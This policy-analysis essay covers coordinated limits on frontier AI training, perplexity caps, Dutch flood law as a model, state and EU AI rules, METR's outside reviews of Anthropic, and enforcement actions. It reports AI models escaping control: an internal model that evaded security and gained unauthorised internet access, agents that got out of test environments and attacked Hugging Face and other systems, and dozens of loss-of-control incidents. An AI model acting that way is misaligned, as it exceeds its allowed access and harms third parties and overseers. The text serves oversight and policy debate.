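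OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got past security safeguards and gained internet access without permission. The company was reacting to its own failure, and neither company made its delay conditional on the other's. The timing therefore doesn't establish that the labs are in a stag hunt, with each holding back because the other did. But each now has some evidence that its main rival will accept a delay, and in a stag hunt that evidence raises p, its estimate of the probability that the other will hold back.

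### A common limit

Several people at the labs now want a limit that applies to every lab. Axios reported on 24 November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. That would protect the public from misuse, but labs would still compete to build stronger models. Internal models can also cause harm outside the lab, since OpenAI never intended to release the research model behind most of the July attack on Hugging Face.

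Two days before that report, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a way to define a shared limit. In Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he suggests that labs compare their models by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability p₁ to the first token of a passage, p₂ to the second and so on up to n tokens, then:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

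Lower values are better, and a value of 0.7 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 50%. Pachocki expects new transformative abilities to appear at around 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to commit to not crossing a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. OpenAI published some of its own perplexity figures to start the process, although they help its competitors see where it stands.

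In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) objects that the measure isn't comparable between labs, because Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word. Suppose two models predict a 100-word passage equally well, so that the logarithms add up to −91 for both. If one lab splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 160, their models score 0.70 and 0.57, and the second seems to be far past the limit. A fairly easy solution is to use the same test passages and divide by the number of characters instead of tokens.

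The other, more serious difficulty is that labs can improve a model after pretraining, for instance with reinforcement learning, without improving its perplexity. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated the size of this effect using models whose weights anyone can download. Among those with the same perplexity, scores on a broad index of capabilities rose 52% as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same were true of the leading labs, a year's progress would take about 23 months under a perplexity cap, with a range of 16 to 34. Ivanov doubts that the result transfers neatly to those labs, and a cap would push them to put more effort into methods it doesn't restrict. A cap would therefore slow capability gains but not stop them.

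Because nobody knows where the danger lies, a lab would still gain by going slightly further than its rivals even if they all agreed on a common line. Agreeing on 0.70, for example, doesn't make catastrophe any more likely at 0.69. Barrett and Dannenberg's students could also agree on a target, but when the true threshold was uncertain they did not contribute enough to reach it. A common line does define cheating clearly, which is necessary both for conditional promises between labs and for promises a government enforces.

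OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea on 30 November in the company's essay *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue for limits on how capable superintelligent AI becomes relative to people, and for shared safety standards that become stricter as models improve. They also want to keep building smarter AI, and they describe competition as a source of progress and a protection against concentrated power. The essay was a starting point for negotiation and did not bind OpenAI to stop at any particular level.

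*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for a slower pace in September, and by November Amodei wanted part of that slowdown required by law. His outline for legislation includes speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and broader rules on pace. Of these proposals, a law comes closest to the enforced rule in the games, and it is the only one that would still work if the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma. It would bind only companies within its jurisdiction, so Amodei also wants coordination with China.

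Labs could make their conditional promises more useful without waiting for a law. Mengesha, a researcher on AI governance, has proposed a registry of if-then response plans. A lab might file an entry such as "If two other developers confirm that they have stopped at 0.70, we will stop there within seven days." If three labs filed matching entries, the labs, their staff and regulators would all know in advance that each lab was willing to stop if the others did. The entries would also reveal a deadlock if every lab had promised to stop only after another lab stopped. A registry can't make anyone keep a promise, so it would help most in a stag hunt, where the labs want to hold back together and mainly lack a reason to believe one another.

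## Checking and enforcing commitments from outside

A lab can still break a promise it has filed in a registry. The Netherlands, by contrast, has set its flood protection standard in law and made named bodies responsible for meeting it. The country has not had a flood on the scale of the 1953 disaster since, so the system has had to last without a new one to remind people why they pay for it.

### Dutch flood law

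In the 1930s, engineers at Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch national water agency, realised that a severe storm could send the sea over many dikes in the south-west. The government set up a storm surge commission in 1939, with one of these engineers, Johan van Veen, as its secretary. The war and then rebuilding the country took priority over the dikes. On the night of 31 January 1953, the sea broke through and killed 1,836 people in the Netherlands.

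Within three weeks the government appointed a Delta Committee to decide how strong the defences should be. The mathematician David van Dantzig treated this as an economic problem. A higher dike costs more but makes a flood less likely, so the country should stop building when the next centimetre costs as much as the damage it would prevent. In simplified form, the best yearly chance of a flood is:

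p = (k × r) / (a × V)

Here k is the cost of raising the dike by a metre, r is the interest rate, V is the loss in a flood, and a measures how quickly the chance of a flood falls as the dike rises. With invented figures of €200 million for k, 4% for r, 3 for a and €50 billion for V, the acceptable chance of a flood is about 1 in 19,000 per year. If the property behind the dike doubles in value, the acceptable chance halves, so officials know how to revise the standard.

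The Dutch parliament put nationwide standards into the Flood Defences Act of 1996. Lodder (2025) gives the standards as water levels with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,250, depending on the area. Over 75 years, the chance is about 0.75% to 6%. New standards followed on 1 January 2017. According to the Delta Programme, the national plan for flood protection and fresh water, they are strictest where a flood could kill many people or do great economic damage.

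Dutch law and policy cover all five questions to ask of a plan. The measure is a flood defence that meets the standard. The capacity comes from a dedicated Delta Fund and from the 21 regional water authorities, which raise their own taxes. These authorities and Rijkswaterstaat are responsible for the work, and the Delta Programme gives 2050 as the deadline for every primary defence to comply. For evidence, each authority must assess its primary defences every twelve years and report to the minister, as *Assessing safety* explains for HHNK, the authority north of Amsterdam. A Delta Commissioner also proposes measures to the government every year.

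The inspections matter because years without a disaster are weak evidence of safety. If the chance of a disaster were 1 in 100 a year, the Netherlands would still have a 48% chance of getting through the 73 years since 1953 without one (0.99⁷³ ≈ 0.48). Most of the people who pay for the Dutch dikes also live behind them, an advantage that Kerr County lacked.

The law has not yet brought everyone the base level of protection, though. Jorissen, Kraaij and Tromp (2016), in *Dutch flood protection policy and measures based on risk assessment*, expected about half of the primary defences to need reinforcement under the new standards. The Delta Programme (2024) estimated that 80% of people had the base level of protection in 2020 and that 82% would have it by 2029. To reach everyone by 2050, coverage would then have to grow almost four times as fast. In September 2026 the Delta Commissioner, Co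 Verdaas, warned that the country must at least double its spending on water and that even this would not prevent all the damage from climate change (DutchNews, *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns*, 2026). A government could ignore that warning, but it would have to do so in public, and anyone could measure the shortfall against a legal standard and a date.

### What the rules require of frontier labs

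By contrast, the American state laws mostly let each lab write its own standard and then require the lab to follow it.

California's law, SB 53, applies in full to frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework, summarise their risk assessments before releasing powerful new models, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. They must also confidentially disclose summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, as Anthropic notes in its endorsement of the bill. The state's attorney general can sue a company that breaks its own framework. But Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

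The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. It mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophes, plus cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI might not have had to report the break-in at Hugging Face, since nobody was hurt and it happened during a test.

New York's RAISE Act shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours and sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Illinois was the first state to require audits. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the Illinois law in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

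The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. Companies that sign the voluntary code of practice agree to send the European Commission's AI Office a safety report on each such model by the time they release it. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026.

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

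| Rule | Dates | Main duties | Checks and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Publish a framework and follow it, and report incidents within 15 days | Attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Publish a framework, and report incidents within 72 hours | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
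| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar to California's | Independent audit every year from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Duties since 2 August 2025, enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 | Assess and reduce severe risks, and report serious incidents | Commission can test models, restrict sales, and fine up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| White House accord | Signed 29 September 2026 | Form a safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 | No fines; minimum standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027 |

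The American fines are small for companies of this size. Gallagher put Anthropic's revenue early in 2026 at nearly $20 billion a year, or about $1 million every 26 minutes. If keeping a promise would delay a release and cost the company $100 million, a $1 million fine would not make the promise worth keeping, even if the state were certain to catch the violation. The maximum European fine for the same company would be $600 million, which is enough if the chance of a full fine is above one in six. In both places, lawsuits and bad publicity also deter companies from breaking promises.

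The White House timetable has a different weakness. The companies have to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due.

### An audit against a weak standard

Anthropic was the first major lab to publish a plan for complying with SB 53, on 19 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It could have submitted its Responsible Scaling Policy but wrote a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control, and sorts models into tiers by capability. Anthropic kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of best practice, which may go beyond the law or differ from it.

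Gallagher objects that the detailed promises are now voluntary, while the legally binding compliance framework is vague and sets no binding safeguards for its tiers. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the framework, because it is easy to comply with. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, adds that it has no binding provisions on models used inside the company. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the exchange in which Dario Amodei defended the separate framework as necessary for flexibility.

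Labs have a legal incentive to make this choice. Suppose a careful lab has a 95% chance of keeping any one promise in a given year. If it makes ten independent promises, it has a 40% chance of breaking at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰), compared with about 10% if it makes two. A lab that wants to avoid fines should therefore promise as little as the law allows, even if it intends to do much more.

Even if SB 53 had covered Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, it would not have stopped the company from dropping the policy's pause commitment in February 2026. The law lets a company change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, and Anthropic explained its change even without that requirement. But the state could have enforced the commitment until Anthropic removed it.

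Gallagher would have someone else write the standards. In American accounting, an expert non-profit body writes the rules under the supervision of a federal regulator, and companies can't choose the rules for their own audits. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a similar system for AI, in which a government sets the outcomes and licenses competing private bodies to work out the technical methods.

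Others think it is too early for fixed standards. Gallagher quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who considers it a strength that SB 53 is not prescriptive, because the technology changes too fast for officials to know the best rules. Ajeya Cotra of METR makes a stronger version of this argument in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra writes that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies' claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra argues that reviewers should first produce and publish much more evidence, so that labs and independent scientists can work out standards together.

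The Dutch example supports Cotra on numerical limits. Van Dantzig could estimate how much raising a dike reduced the chance of a flood because the country had decades of tide records. Nobody has comparable records for estimating how much improving safeguards reduces the chance of an AI catastrophe, so an auditor could not measure compliance with a legal limit of one catastrophe in 10,000 years.

A law could still require labs to give each promised safeguard an owner, a deadline and a test, while letting them choose the safeguards. It could also require the auditor to state publicly what evidence the lab provided and what it refused to provide. The Dutch have revised their flood standards several times since the Delta Committee reported, but the early ones were useful.

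### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic show what outsiders can achieve before such standards exist. In its risk report of August 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as their best guess, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal the risk if it were higher.

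That last doubt greatly reduces what the rating is worth. Suppose there is a 20% chance beforehand that the risk is high. If the assessment returns "low" for 90% of safe models but also for 60% of dangerous ones, then after a "low" result the chance of high risk is still about 14%:

(0.20 × 0.60) / (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.90) ≈ 0.14

If the assessment missed only 10% of dangerous models, the chance would fall to about 3%.

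METR's review was limited because its reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact what they wrote. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Examples missing from the public version made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

A company's report also can't reveal what the company has overlooked. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic did not notice a gap in its classifiers for eleven months. After disclosing the gap, the company raised its rating of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapon, though to no higher than "low". A reviewer sending test requests through the system during those months might have found the gap.

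METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's evidence in a May review of the company's February risk report. METR agreed that the risk from AI automating research was very low, but would probably have disagreed based on that evidence alone. The evidence included a survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

By November METR had much better access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI research. The public report had put the research speed-up below a factor of two. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version put the speed-up just below two and added that it might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from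 one of the private indicators. Five days after METR published its review, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold.

Readers had to take much of this on trust. A companion assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other AI developers. This may be a good reason, but the redactions leave outside scientists unable to do what Cotra recommends.

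Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes. An accountant with such ties might have to decline the audit. METR's criticisms suggest that it has not simply approved what Anthropic wrote, but outsiders would find it hard to tell if friendship had softened a criticism.

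Anthropic has answered some of these objections. On 15 October it announced that six METR staff would get nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, and that Anthropic could not veto the publication of their risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). The company can still end the arrangement, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government supervisors, though Amodei has compared the two.

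Preparing for an outside review can uncover problems before the review begins. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had got into real computer systems during tests, and found three. In August, staff gathering transcripts for METR noticed that the search had missed a set, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

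### The people who carry warnings out

Reviewers and regulators often need an employee to tell them where to look. SB 53 protects staff who work on the risks of critical safety incidents if they report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A company may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to act. The protection does not mention journalists or private evaluators such as METR.

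This gap is relevant to a dispute at OpenAI. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, according to the Associated Press. Korbak reported being told the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that how OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

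The two accounts may describe the same conduct. A company can have a legitimate rule about how staff share secrets, and an employee can break it while trying to give an evaluator accurate information. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether that happened here, or whether the company would have dismissed people who had other reasons for breaking the same rule. An independent reviewer with access to the messages and to earlier cases could settle much of this.

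Fear can keep a problem from being reported even when many employees notice it. Suppose ten people notice a problem, and each independently has a 30% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one of them reports it is 97%. If fear cuts each person's chance to 5%, that figure drops to 40%. A lab that invites an outside evaluator should therefore state in writing what staff may share with the evaluator and who decides in doubtful cases. Lawmakers could also extend whistleblower protections to staff who report problems to approved evaluators.

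### Enforcement under way

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July attack on Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta accuses the company of misleading the public about its safety and of knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. The suit relies on two older, general laws. One bans unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices, and the other lets the state act against a *public nuisance*, which is something that interferes with rights the whole community shares.

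According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If this is true, outsiders relying on the company's disclosures knew of at most about a third of the incidents. The state learned of the larger number during an investigation that included a subpoena, which METR cannot issue.

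OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single the company out for a problem every major lab has identified, and pointed to its detailed reports and stronger safeguards since the attack. Other labs' incidents support his first point, but they don't rebut the charge that OpenAI misled people. The company's openness since July is a better defence, though it would be weaker if the state can prove that more than 50 incidents stayed private.

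The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and its operating company. The total would be only $400,000 if a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, but could be far larger if it counted each misled customer. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged practices, and wants court orders to change how it works. Such orders could matter most, because a judge can punish a company that disobeys one, but they may take a long time. Californian cities and counties brought a nuisance claim against lead paint makers in 2000, and the case ended in a $305 million settlement in 2019.

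Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, after both disclosed that agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models.

The Commission's large fines may not apply to these incidents. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this covers the tests in which the agents escaped. The argument looks strongest for OpenAI's research model, which did most of the damage in July and was never intended for sale. If those lawyers are right, the Commission could demand safeguards for the models that Europeans use but would have little power over tests done before release.
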